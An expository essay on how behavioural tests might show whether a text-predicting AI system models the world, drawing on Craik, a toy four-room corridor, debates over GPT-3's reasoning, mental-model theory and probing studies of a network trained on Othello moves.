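# Behavioural tests for whether a system models the world

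## What is a world model, and what does a text predictor do?

A world model is an internal representation, in a person, animal or machine, of the states of some part of the world and how they change. It can be used to predict what would follow from different actions. A driver who slows down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow it, is using a world model. Researchers have long disputed whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have world models. In behavioural tests, the experimenter chooses the system's inputs and observes its outputs without examining or altering its internal workings. The dispute also bears on reasoning, which one proposal defines as building models, using them to make predictions and rejecting the models that fail.

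Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes widely differing views of what language models learn. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict the next word across many texts learns a compressed, usable representation of the world that produced them. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati attributes the same performance to approximate retrieval from an enormous memorised store. A possibility between these two is that the systems have learned many brittle shortcuts. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense.

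### Predicting the next piece of text

A text predictor is a system trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. A language model does this with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 handles as "met", "aph" and "ysics". In training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable, and repeats this for trillions of tokens in the larger systems. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

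Learning to predict text is only the first stage of how developers make a current system. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, and the finished systems can use tools. In reinforcement learning, the system's attempts are scored, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more probable. All major general-purpose models now go through it to improve their reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, in the news outlet Transformer. A system that can run code may also answer a question about a maze by writing a small simulation of the maze and reading off the result. So "it only predicts text" no longer describes these systems accurately. Whether a system that did only predict text could have a world model is a separate question.

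### Craik's small-scale model

The idea that thought uses internal models owes much to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he asked how an engineer can tell that a bridge will carry a train without building it. He broke the process into three steps. The engineer translates the external situation into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into something in the world, either by building to the design or by recognising that a prediction has come true.

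Craik thought that machines, like minds, could model the world. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely followed the water level at a given place. Craik counted it as a model because it had a "similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates", and it needed to be similar only in the respects that mattered for its purpose. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and prepare for situations before they arose.

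Later uses of the term often leave out the words about possible actions. Researchers now apply "world model" to two different things. A *state representation* records the current situation, such as where the pieces are on a board. A *transition function* is the rule for how one state leads to the next. In its simplest form, which *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) uses, the rule is sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), so the current state and action determine the next state. When chance plays a part, the function gives a probability for each possible next state, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

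In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that a world model represent the state of the world, and leave the effects of actions to future work. On their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, can compute that state from the network's internal activity. To keep the definition from becoming trivial, they add conditions, including that no equally simple function can compute the state directly from the input, because then the network would only be passing along information already in its input.

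*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a reinforcement learning paper, uses a more demanding notion of a world model. Its agent has a large network that learns to represent its environment (the real or simulated domain in which it acts and observes) in compressed form and to predict what comes next. A separate, much smaller controller learns the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. This combination of representation and prediction is closer to what Craik had in mind. A test of prediction has to look for both, because working out the result of an action requires both the present state and the transition function.

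### A corridor of four rooms

To see the differences in a toy case, suppose a system receives only the following description in words. Four rooms, A, B, C and D, stand in a row from left to right. A person starts in A and moves one room at a time, left or right. At either end, a move into the wall leaves the person in the same room. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied this corridor, among other small environments, as a task for transformers, the type of network that underlies language models. The corridor's whole transition function fits in a small table.

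| Room now | After "left" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | A | C |
| C | B | D |
| D | C | D |

The person now reports five moves, "left, right, right, left, right", and asks where they are. The right answer is C. For a text predictor, this is another next-token prediction, and a system that puts most of its probability on "C" has answered correctly. It might arrive at an answer in at least three ways.

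It might use **recall**, which means reproducing or lightly adapting material seen in training. If the training text contained this exact string of moves with its answer, recall gives the right answer. If the closest match was "right, right, right, left, right", which differs by one word, recall gives D, which is wrong.

It might use a **heuristic**, a local rule that gives right answers in many cases without representing the state of the domain. In Mitchell's example, a network trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones had learned to associate rulers with malignancy, because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. A comparable rule for the corridor uses only the last three moves and gives the room where that ending most often leads. Three rights in a row lead to D from any room, so the rule is always right on strings that end that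 way. Over all strings of twenty moves, it is right about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. But the ending "right, left, right" leads to D more often than to any other room, so the rule also gives D here.

Or it might use a **model**, keeping one room in memory and using the table to update it after each move. A wall blocks the first "left", so the person stays in A. The remaining moves take them to B, C, B and finally C.

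The model is also by far the smallest way of getting every answer right. A blocked move leaves the person in place, so every sequence of lefts and rights is legal, and there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of length twenty. A lookup table, which stores an output for every possible input, needs an entry for each sequence, and would double in size if a twenty-first move were added. The model needs only the starting room and the eight entries above, however long the sequence is. It can be this small because many different histories end in the same room, and only the current room affects what happens next. Hundreds of thousands of histories end in room C, for example, and the model can treat them all alike.

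However, a complete lookup table and the model give identical answers for strings of up to twenty moves. Li and colleagues raise the same problem with noughts and crosses. A program could predict every position in that game from a stored list of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They therefore define a world model by what happens inside a network rather than by its accuracy.

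Real networks do not always fit neatly under one of these headings. Liu and colleagues proved that, for any chosen corridor length and move string length, a transformer with only two layers can track the walker's position. It detects in parallel where the walk last touched an end of the corridor, instead of stepping through the moves one by one. The transformers they trained on many small environments of this kind also found shortcuts, using far fewer layers than there are steps to simulate, but these shortcuts were brittle and did poorly on strings of unfamiliar length. I would hesitate to call a correct parallel shortcut a "heuristic", since it gives the right state for every string it covers, but a network that fails on longer walks has not quite learned the table either. When the researchers trained networks to write down intermediate steps, the networks easily learned the step-by-step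 solution. This matters for current systems because they often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

Having a model is a matter of degree. Mitchell reports a scale, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that ranks models by the questions they can help to answer. A lookup table is at the bottom. A map is one step up, and a map of the corridor would show which room lies between A and C. The next step is an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets whose parts move. The equivalent for the corridor can track the walker from room to room. A simulator is at the top because it can also handle changes to the set-up. If someone locked the door between B and C, the same five moves would end in B, and a system that can work this out has something more flexible than a record of how the corridor usually behaves.

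### A wrong model and no model

A wrong answer doesn't show that a system has no model, because the system may have a model that is false. Imagine a system that tracks the walker through every move but represents the corridor as a loop, so that going left from A leads to D. For the five moves above, it gives B. Over all strings of twenty moves, it names the right room about a quarter of the time. That is no better than guessing and far worse than the three-move rule, which has no model.

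The pattern of the loop's errors reveals it, because anyone who has worked out the mistaken floor plan can predict all its answers, right or wrong. The three-move rule has no floor plan. After "right, left, right" it puts the walker in D, and if the next move is "left" it puts the walker in A. After three rights it also puts the walker in D, but a further "left" now leads to C. The same move from the same room has two different results, which is impossible in any fixed arrangement of four rooms.

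GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, made elementary mistakes about physical objects. These mistakes were evidence that any world model it had was inaccurate, but much weaker evidence that it had none. People are often wrong about the world too, and we don't conclude that they have no model of it. Craik expected even a good model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the process it imitates.

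### A vague term and no standard test

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as having a world model. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says the term lacks a precise definition. Zhu still finds it loosely defined in 2026, applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Li and colleagues recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were disagreeing about.

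Millière and Buckner conclude that there is no standard method for finding out whether a language model has a world model, partly because the notion is vague. Even with a perfect definition, it would still be hard to devise an experiment whose result depends on whether the system relies on shallow heuristics or on an internal representation of how the environment works.

Millière and Buckner discuss an indirect test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the code of a text game about an everyday task, such as building a campfire, and asked it to write a new game about a different task. The reasoning was that a system able to write a working simulation of a task may also be able to simulate the task internally. GPT-4 produced a runnable game in 28 per cent of cases, and in 57 per cent when it could correct its code after seeing error messages. Millière and Buckner call this very tentative evidence.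 That seems right, since a game can run without simulating its task correctly, and GPT-4 could have adapted much of the code from the example. For stronger evidence, they would want a detailed analysis of what the model's internal activity encodes, which outsiders cannot carry out on GPT-4 because its developer has not released its parameters.

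## What does it mean to define reasoning as building, using and rejecting models?

The definition of reasoning as building models, predicting from them and rejecting the ones that fail has no known author, although each part has older versions. It is narrower than the usual definitions. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describes reasoning as a cognitive process that uses evidence, arguments and logic to reach conclusions or make judgments. It would be hard to design an experiment around that description, because a system that gives the right conclusion may have used the evidence or may have met the conclusion in its training text, and the description doesn't specify anything else to check.

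The corridor of four rooms can illustrate how each ability would appear in behaviour. Suppose a system receives no floor plan, only a record of some of the walker's moves and the rooms they led to. To build a model, it has to infer a floor plan from that record. An experimenter can't see whether it has done so, but can ask about routes missing from the record and check whether a single floor plan would explain all the answers. To use the model, the system has to predict where an untried route leads.

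An experimenter can see whether a system rejects its model only when an observation contradicts that model. In the earlier example, the system represents the corridor as a loop, with D joined to A. The experimenter now tells it that the walker stepped left from A and stayed in A. If the system has given up the loop, its answer about stepping right from D should also change, although nobody has mentioned D. If it has only stored the correction, it will answer correctly about A but still say that stepping right from D leads to A.

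None of these signs alone is strong evidence that a system models the world. A heuristic also makes predictions, and a system that withdrew every claim a user objected to would appear to reject failed models.

*Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) defines reasoning in nearly the same way. It describes human reasoning as fundamentally model-based. A scientist, for example, decides which entities, variables and laws are involved before drawing any inference. On this view, many errors come from a faulty model rather than faulty logic, because someone who leaves out an important constraint can reason validly to a wrong conclusion. Older planning programs were given their entities, actions and constraints in advance, in a formal language. Language-model agents typically work out a problem's structure and solution in a single stream of text, and the structure can change along the way.

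### The 2020 argument over GPT-3

The lack of a definition of reasoning caused trouble in a 2020 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum. In *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, the researcher Alex Turner questioned GPT-3 about imaginary physics, such as the path of a bullet without gravity. He used a text-adventure game, and later added a warning that the game's first reply came from an older model, GPT-2.

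A sceptical reader pointed out that GPT-3 had partly memorised a large body of web text, probably including many basic physics questions, so some of its answers might amount to a web search followed by a paraphrase. Turner asked for the least impressive test that could convince the reader otherwise. The reader replied that Turner had not defined reasoning, even informally, so it was unclear how reasoning differed from interpolating between known examples.

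The same reader then suggested two criteria. The first was sensitivity to small changes of meaning. Two questions that differ by one word, such as "left" instead of "right" in a list of moves, can have quite different answers, and a system that reasons should answer both correctly and be able to explain the difference. The second was that a problem should need several dependent steps, so that no single stored fact could supply the answer. Another participant much preferred the second criterion, because sensitivity to meaning would show only that GPT-3 converts text into some representation of its meaning, which this participant already believed, and not that it reasons with that representation.

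Later test designs still use both criteria, but these cover only part of the definition of reasoning as building, using and rejecting models. Completing dependent steps shows that a system can apply a rule repeatedly. A pocket calculator can do that with a rule someone else built into it, and it never has to reject the rule.

One participant admitted to habitually dismissing each new success as mere pattern-matching and then raising the bar. To counter this, the participant asked the sceptics to name the simplest problem that would separate reasoning from pattern-matching, and to commit to changing their minds if GPT-3 solved it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* complains of the same habit among critics more broadly. It says they find a trivial task that a new system fails and claim that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger system of the same kind succeeds within a few years, and the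 critics move on to a slightly harder task.

A sceptic proposed the Turing test with competent judges. Others objected that the judges would still have to decide what to ask, which was the question under discussion. The sceptic answered that people recognised fire long before they could define it chemically, and that committing to a benchmark in advance had gone badly before. Researchers once thought that beating the world chess champion would be a definitive sign of intelligence, but changed their minds after the chess computer Deep Blue did it. When pressed for a more precise test, the sceptic proposed that a system should solve unseen levels of a puzzle game in less than ten times the average human playing time.

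The chess example is a reason not to rely on a single achievement as the test, since a system may reach it in a way nobody anticipated. It is a weaker objection to predicting a pattern of right and wrong answers that only a system with a model would give. The corridor example has such a pattern, in which a correction about A changes the answer about D.

### A generator and a critic

In a later discussion on the same forum, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described abstract reasoning as a game between a "babbler" and a "critic". The babbler produces an inner monologue that sounds like the person arguing confidently, without trying to express an idea the person already has. After a while the person steps back to check whether the monologue makes sense, proves too much or has counterexamples. Most monologues fail, and the babbler tries again. Nostalgebraist compared this to writing code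 and then seeing whether it compiles.

The critic must be able to discard a whole passage, because the babbler has to generate text for some time before there is anything coherent to assess. GPT-3 could not take back a token, so it had already made a bad argument by the time the argument was recognisable as bad. This was one of nostalgebraist's reasons for doubting such models, along with the suspicion that they rely on compressed memorisation.

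Another participant said the description matched their experience of writing and working through proofs, but that in conversation a line of thought often reached its goal without any rejected attempts. Nostalgebraist had not claimed that everyone reasons by babbling and rejecting. An experimenter who waits for a visible change of mind may therefore miss reasoning that was right the first time, and has to create situations in which a good first guess will turn out wrong.

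Current systems write text that looks like a critic's work. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists self-checking among the kinds of sentence found in their chains of thought, with typical openings such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check". Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a system which tries out lines of thought, finds its own errors and tries again is performing a form of reasoning, even if it doesn't fully understand the concepts involved. They expect this reasoning to be brittle, however. The chains look convincingly like a record of thought, but Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that much of the text is useless and can be removed. A text predictor can learn where people tend to write "Wait, is that correct?", just as it can with any other phrase.

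*Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) offers a measure of the critic that ignores such phrases. A language model with fixed parameters proposes the next step in solving a problem. A gate either keeps the step or discards it, in which case the model draws another from the same point. Let q be the problem, p the steps kept so far, s a proposed next step and p ⊕ s the solution so far with s added. V(q, p ⊕ s) is the probability that the model will reach the right final answer if it carries on from there. The gate's rejections are useful if

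E[V(q, p ⊕ s) | s accepted] > E[V(q, p ⊕ s)].

The left side is the average chance of success after the steps the gate accepts, and the right side is the average after all the steps the model might propose at that point. Suppose half of the proposed steps leave an 80 per cent chance of success and the other half leave a 20 per cent chance, so the average is 50 per cent. A gate that accepts steps at random leaves the average at 50 per cent. A gate that accepts 90 per cent of the good steps and 30 per cent of the bad ones raises it to 65 per cent. The comparison must use steps proposed at the same point, because a gate could otherwise score well by recognising which problems are easy.

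The inequality does not specify what the gate responds to. If short steps happened to work better, a gate that preferred short steps would satisfy the inequality without representing the problem. The three-part definition is stricter because it counts a rejection as reasoning only when a model's prediction has failed.

### Conjectures, refutations and three coins

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) and earlier work that scientists propose theories that go well beyond their evidence, then try to refute them by finding predictions that fail. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can establish. He thought that a theory compatible with every possible observation gives no information about the world. He also argued that criticism lets people reject a mistaken theory instead of dying by acting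 on it, an idea that recalls Craik's small-scale model.

Popper said much less about where theories come from. He thought inventing a theory was a matter for psychology, not logic. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to test a machine, as a short program shows.

The program holds three models of a coin, in which the chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. It starts with all three equally probable and then observes ten tosses, eight of them heads. If the chance of heads is h, the probability of that particular sequence is h⁸(1 − h)². The program calculates this for each model and divides each result by the sum of the three. This gives the new probability of each model, because all three started out equally probable.

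| Chance of heads in the model | Probability of the observed tosses | Probability of the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000016 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.0067 | 0.87 |

The program can now predict the next toss. It weights each model's prediction by that model's new probability and gives heads a 76 per cent chance, up from 50 per cent at the start. It can also reject models, but the programmer has to choose a probability below which it drops them, because ten tosses can make the 0.2 model very improbable but never impossible. Popper met the same difficulty with theories that involve chance. No run of results strictly contradicts such theories, so he concluded that scientists must agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations.

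On a loose reading of the definition, a few lines of code can reason. But the program can't consider a fourth possibility. Suppose a machine flips the coin so that heads and tails alternate. After twenty tosses, the program gives the fair coin a probability of about 0.98 and the next toss an even chance of heads. It will keep making that prediction however long the pattern continues, though a child would soon spot it. The program becomes more confident in a false model because its three probabilities always add up to one, so it can never reject all three models.

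"Build" therefore has to mean constructing candidates that nobody has supplied. A better program might hold only the parts for making rules, such as the idea that the next toss can depend on the last few. Four fixed rules, including alternation, predict a toss from the one before it, and 65,536 predict it from the last four. The program can assemble each rule when it needs it, so no programmer has to write them all out.

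The boundary between constructing and selecting isn't sharp. One could describe the 65,536 rules as a very long list that the programmer supplied in compressed form. People also reuse models far more often than they invent them, and a physicist who recognises that a problem calls for Newton's laws is still reasoning. Building is even harder to tell from selecting in language models, because their training text contains a vast number of models that other people built. To test for building, an experimenter needs a domain where the right model is unlikely to be in that text, and should ask the system for its own hypotheses instead of offering a choice. *Numberwang*, a small pilot experiment, did this by having language models discover a hidden rule about lists of whole numbers by proposing hypotheses and testing them. Most did badly, and the best showed some signs of ability. The task requires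 a system to build, use and reject models, though these results are weak evidence about more recent systems.

### Deduction from given premises

A definition that depends on failed predictions seems to leave out much of what people ordinarily call reasoning. Someone who deduces a conclusion from premises makes no prediction, and no later observation can show that the conclusion didn't follow. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection to any definition that requires a world model. They note that mathematics, formal logic and many puzzles have explicit rules, and they think the requirement confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. They instead define reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the input to the output, in which each step and the decision to stop depend on what the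 search has reached so far.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird holds that people also build models when they deduce. In his account (*Deductive Reasoning*, 1999), each mental model stands for one possibility that the premises allow. A conclusion is possible if it holds in at least one of these models and necessary if it holds in all of them.

The premise "There is a circle or a triangle, or both" allows three models: a circle alone, a triangle alone, and both together. Someone might conclude too quickly that there is only one shape. That is true in two of the models, but the model with both shapes is a counterexample, so they must reject the conclusion. Adding the premise "There is no triangle" leaves only the model with a circle alone, so "There is a circle" follows necessarily.

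The reasoner doesn't need to know anything about the subject. As Johnson-Laird notes, people who know nothing about atonality can still work out that a piece is nondeterministic if they learn that it is atonal and that everything atonal is nondeterministic. *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning* describes a similar inference about sonatas, in which the reasoner imagines a few tokens that stand for the sonatas and tags each with the properties the premises give it. If the conclusion holds for these tokens, the reasoner can look for another arrangement that fits the premises but makes the conclusion false. There isn't one, so the inference is valid.

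On this account, deduction involves building models and rejecting what fails, but the definition has to be widened slightly to cover it. The reasoner often rejects a conclusion rather than a model, and the test is an imagined situation rather than an observation. Johnson-Laird accepts this wider sense. In *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), he describes reasoning as a simulation of the world filled out with knowledge, and says human rationality rests on our ability to refute bad inferences with counterexamples.

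Other psychologists think that people deduce by applying formal rules to sentences, without picturing any situation. Lance Rips's computer program PSYCOP works this way. Suppose the premises are that a test can continue only if a turbine is rotating, and that the turbine isn't rotating. A rule-based system can assume that the test continues, derive that the turbine is rotating, notice the contradiction and discard the assumption. It has made and refuted a conjecture without representing a turbine. In 1999 Johnson-Laird called the matter controversial. By 2010 he held that the formal-rule theory had run into difficulties and that people made the systematic errors his own theory predicted.

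That evidence is about people, however, and a machine can clearly deduce by rules alone. If "model" means a world model, the definition excludes such a machine. This is a weakness in a general definition of reasoning, but it matters less for finding out whether a system models the world, because such a test should exclude a program that only rearranges sentences. Explicit rules also don't remove the need for a model. The corridor has explicit rules, for example, but anyone who follows the walker through it one move at a time must keep track of a room.

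### Whether reasoning comes in degrees

In the 2020 debate, one participant asked why GPT-3 was not already a general intelligence if it could both recognise patterns and reason. Another responded by asking why crows, which can do both, have no civilisation. A system might reason, but less well than a human.

The psychological evidence supports treating reasoning as a matter of degree. Johnson-Laird says that people without training in logic have only a "modicum" of deductive competence. *An overview of the mental model theory* notes that people find it easier to reason from one model than from several, and that they tend to focus on one possibility and overlook the rest. Santamaria, Byrne and Espino remark in *Counterexample availability* that little is known about how people search for counterexamples, including whether the search is automatic.

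An experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, which Johnson-Laird recounts, shows how uneven the ability to reject models can be. Wason laid out four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked people which cards they had to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. Most chose the A alone, or the A and the 2. They left out the 3, although an A on its other side would refute the rule, as nearly everyone agrees on seeing such a card. When Wason used a sensible everyday rule instead of one about letters and numbers, many people chose correctly.

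The people in Wason's experiment could recognise a refutation but didn't look for one. A test of a machine should therefore check separately whether the system recognises an observation that contradicts its model and whether it seeks out observations that might. The test should also allow for the effect of content. Many people handle a familiar rule well and an abstract one badly, and we don't usually conclude that they can't reason, so the same pattern shouldn't by itself count as evidence that a language model can't.

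Another kind of unevenness was peculiar to GPT-3, which swung between good arguments and gibberish. A sceptic in the 2020 debate argued that a system with a real reasoning process would not do this. One reply was that the software picks each token partly at random, so a good model can still produce a bad run. The same reply distinguished several meanings of "capable". In one sense, a driverless car that sometimes steers into shopfronts isn't capable of driving, however good its other journeys. In another, a single success proves that the capacity exists. In a third, a system is capable if it consistently gives good lines of reasoning a higher probability than bad ones. The second sense is the least useful for experiments, since a lucky guess would meet it, and testing for the other two requires repeated runs.

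Kempt and Lavie report that in 2023 Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni proposed examining machines by giving them psychological tests of reasoning, asking them how they interpret their own reasoning, and reading their source code. An experimenter limited to inputs and outputs can use only the first two methods.

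## Could a text predictor also be a modelling system?

A text predictor could also contain a world model, because "text predictor" refers to a task that a system has learned and "world model" refers to something the system may contain. In the corridor example, a text predictor could find the walker by tracking rooms. Researchers disagree about whether training on text produces systems like that or systems that use a simpler method.

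### The argument from optimal prediction

In the 2020 debate over GPT-3, one participant imagined tearing a page out of *What If?*, Randall Munroe's book of answers to odd physics questions, and asking someone to predict the missing answer. Reusing nouns and verbs from earlier pages would work better than picking words from a dictionary. Working out the physics would work better still, because the predicted numbers would also be closer to those on the missing page. A good enough predictor of text would therefore have to reason about what the text describes.

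Yudkowsky (2023) adds in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply, but a predictor that has seen 8633 must factorise it before it can give 89 a high probability. Similarly, a perfect predictor of scientific papers would have to predict experimental results. Training on text written by humans therefore does not limit a predictor to human ability.

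The corridor example shows how strongly training rewards a system for building a model. The penalty for each token in training is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the system gave to the token that came next. Suppose the training text includes lists of twenty moves, each followed by the correct room. A system that tracks the walker can give that room a probability of 1, so its penalty is zero. The best predictor that uses only the last three moves has an average penalty of about 0.83 bits per list. Its penalty is zero after "right, right, right", when the walker must be in D, but averages 1.5 bits after "right, left, right", when D has a probability of one half and B and C a quarter each.

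So training favours the model, but perhaps only slightly. If the room names make up one token in a million, tracking the walker lowers the average penalty by less than a millionth of a bit per token. Training may find larger reductions elsewhere for a very long time. This is the gap in the argument, which concerns the best possible predictor rather than the one that training finds. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that we can infer little about how well a particular system will do from the minimum of its loss function, the formula that defines the penalty. Yudkowsky himself thought it obvious that GPT-4 would not factorise large numbers.

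*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes in more detail what a good predictor might contain. The paper compares the training text to the output of a camera. The "camera" is everything that turns events into data, including people writing things down and developers collecting and filtering the results. A good predictor would infer hidden facts about the world from the text so far, then predict what the camera will record next. It would need to model more than the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings.

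However, they do not expect a complete simulation, because adding more detail about the world improves prediction less and less. The simulation would probably be detailed near the people producing the text and coarse elsewhere. They also list "a loose collection of heuristics" as one thing a capable language model might turn out to be.

A text predictor's task is to predict what people would write, whether or not it is true. If people usually get a question wrong, the best predictor will reproduce their mistake and may fail a behavioural test, even if its model of the subject is accurate.

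### An octopus and a compressed library

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Those intentions concern things outside language, and text contains only the expressions.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is so good at statistics that it learns to predict one islander's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers the other islander's messages itself.

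Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to sound coherent. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", which used to follow similar messages. The islander finds the reply meaningful only because she supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

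Bender and Koller also cited experimental evidence that models could look more capable than they were. BERT, an earlier language model, had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the test items, which removed the verbal cues it had relied on.

A world model in Craik's sense requires less than Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, needed no contact with the sea. The octopus might likewise learn which actions with ropes and levers lead to which results, and still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile. It is an empirical question whether the messages would contain enough information to teach it this. The bear scene implies that such a system will fail when a new problem depends on how things work, which can be tested. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea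 on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" That reply is evidence about one model from 2019 and doesn't show that every possible text predictor would fail. But the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that models that generate text one token at a time lack world models in principle, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Nostalgebraist, who compared reasoning to a babbler and a critic, also proposed a more mechanical explanation for apparent reasoning, compressed memorisation. On this account, a network first learns regularities such as grammar, which let it store huge amounts of training text in compressed form. Given a prompt, it roughly averages over the stored texts that the prompt resembles, so that superficial patterns cancel out and deeper ones add up. None of this requires understanding, just as Nostalgebraist could shrink a file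 of Alexander Grothendieck's treatise on algebraic geometry with an ordinary compression program without being able to summarise it.

A model might sort a short list of small numbers by averaging over imperfectly memorised programming tutorials, without any procedure that would work on a list of any length. According to nostalgebraist, such a model can be recognised by its unreliability. Its grammar is part of the compressor and so works almost everywhere, whereas its sorting works in some contexts and fails in others. It is also much easier for transformers to memorise examples of an abstraction than to learn the abstraction itself, so they could keep improving for a long time without learning it. Nostalgebraist accepted that at a large enough scale they would have to learn the abstraction or stop improving.

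Unreliable answers may have another cause. In the 2020 debate, a user had GPT-3 write a conversation with a character called Stephen Hawking. The character claimed that three plates with one cookie each held eight cookies. GPT-3 then wrote the user's next line, which corrected the character. The system could produce the correct answer, but it had first continued the text with a wrong one. An experimenter who finds unstable answers should therefore vary the prompt, and make it clear that the task is to answer correctly, before blaming memorisation.

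### A board inside the network

Researchers can investigate the question more directly in a small artificial world, where they know every state and can look inside the network. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs are flipped to the player's colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires keeping track of the flips.

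The researchers trained a small GPT-type network from scratch to continue lists of moves. One set of lists came from about 140,000 games between people, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only a token for each move, such as "C5". Nothing in its input indicated that the tokens stood for squares, which squares were neighbours, or what the rules were.

After training on the random games, the network's first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. The network trained on human games had an error rate of 5.17 per cent. To check for recall, the researchers trained another network without the games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on move lists it could not have seen was still only 0.02 per cent. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning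 Systems* (2026) takes this to rule out simple recall, which seems right. The result doesn't rule out heuristics, because a local rule that works after three of the openings may also work after the fourth.

Next, the researchers looked for a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from that activity, in this case whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares, only slightly better than on an untrained network. Slightly more complex, nonlinear probes were wrong on 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. The comparison with an untrained network matters because even random processing preserves some information about past moves.

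A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its calculation, adjusted its internal activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state, and let the calculation continue. Later layers tended to undo the change, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at each of those layers. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

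Across 1,000 edited positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its unedited predictions were scored against the same altered boards. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is the strongest part of the evidence, because no game in the training data could have contained those boards. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares finding the board in the network to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that shows the exact position in a game. The editing experiment is then like swapping one seed and hearing different moves called out.

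Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed the worry that the nonlinear probes might be computing part of the board themselves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than black or white. With those labels, a linear probe correctly classified 99.6 per cent of squares at its best layer, compared with about 75 per cent with black and white labels. Editing also became simpler, because adding a fixed pattern of activity for "mine" or "yours" at each layer changed the moves as expected, with an average of 0.10 errors.

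*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how much of the board a probe could get right without any information about flips. Its baseline uses facts such as which player first occupied each square and how long ago, which give the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Any accuracy above that baseline must come from information about flips. The evidence still supports a world model after this check, most strongly with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

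### Many local rules

None of this explains how the network works out the board from the moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on LessWrong, presents evidence that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if someone has played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors.

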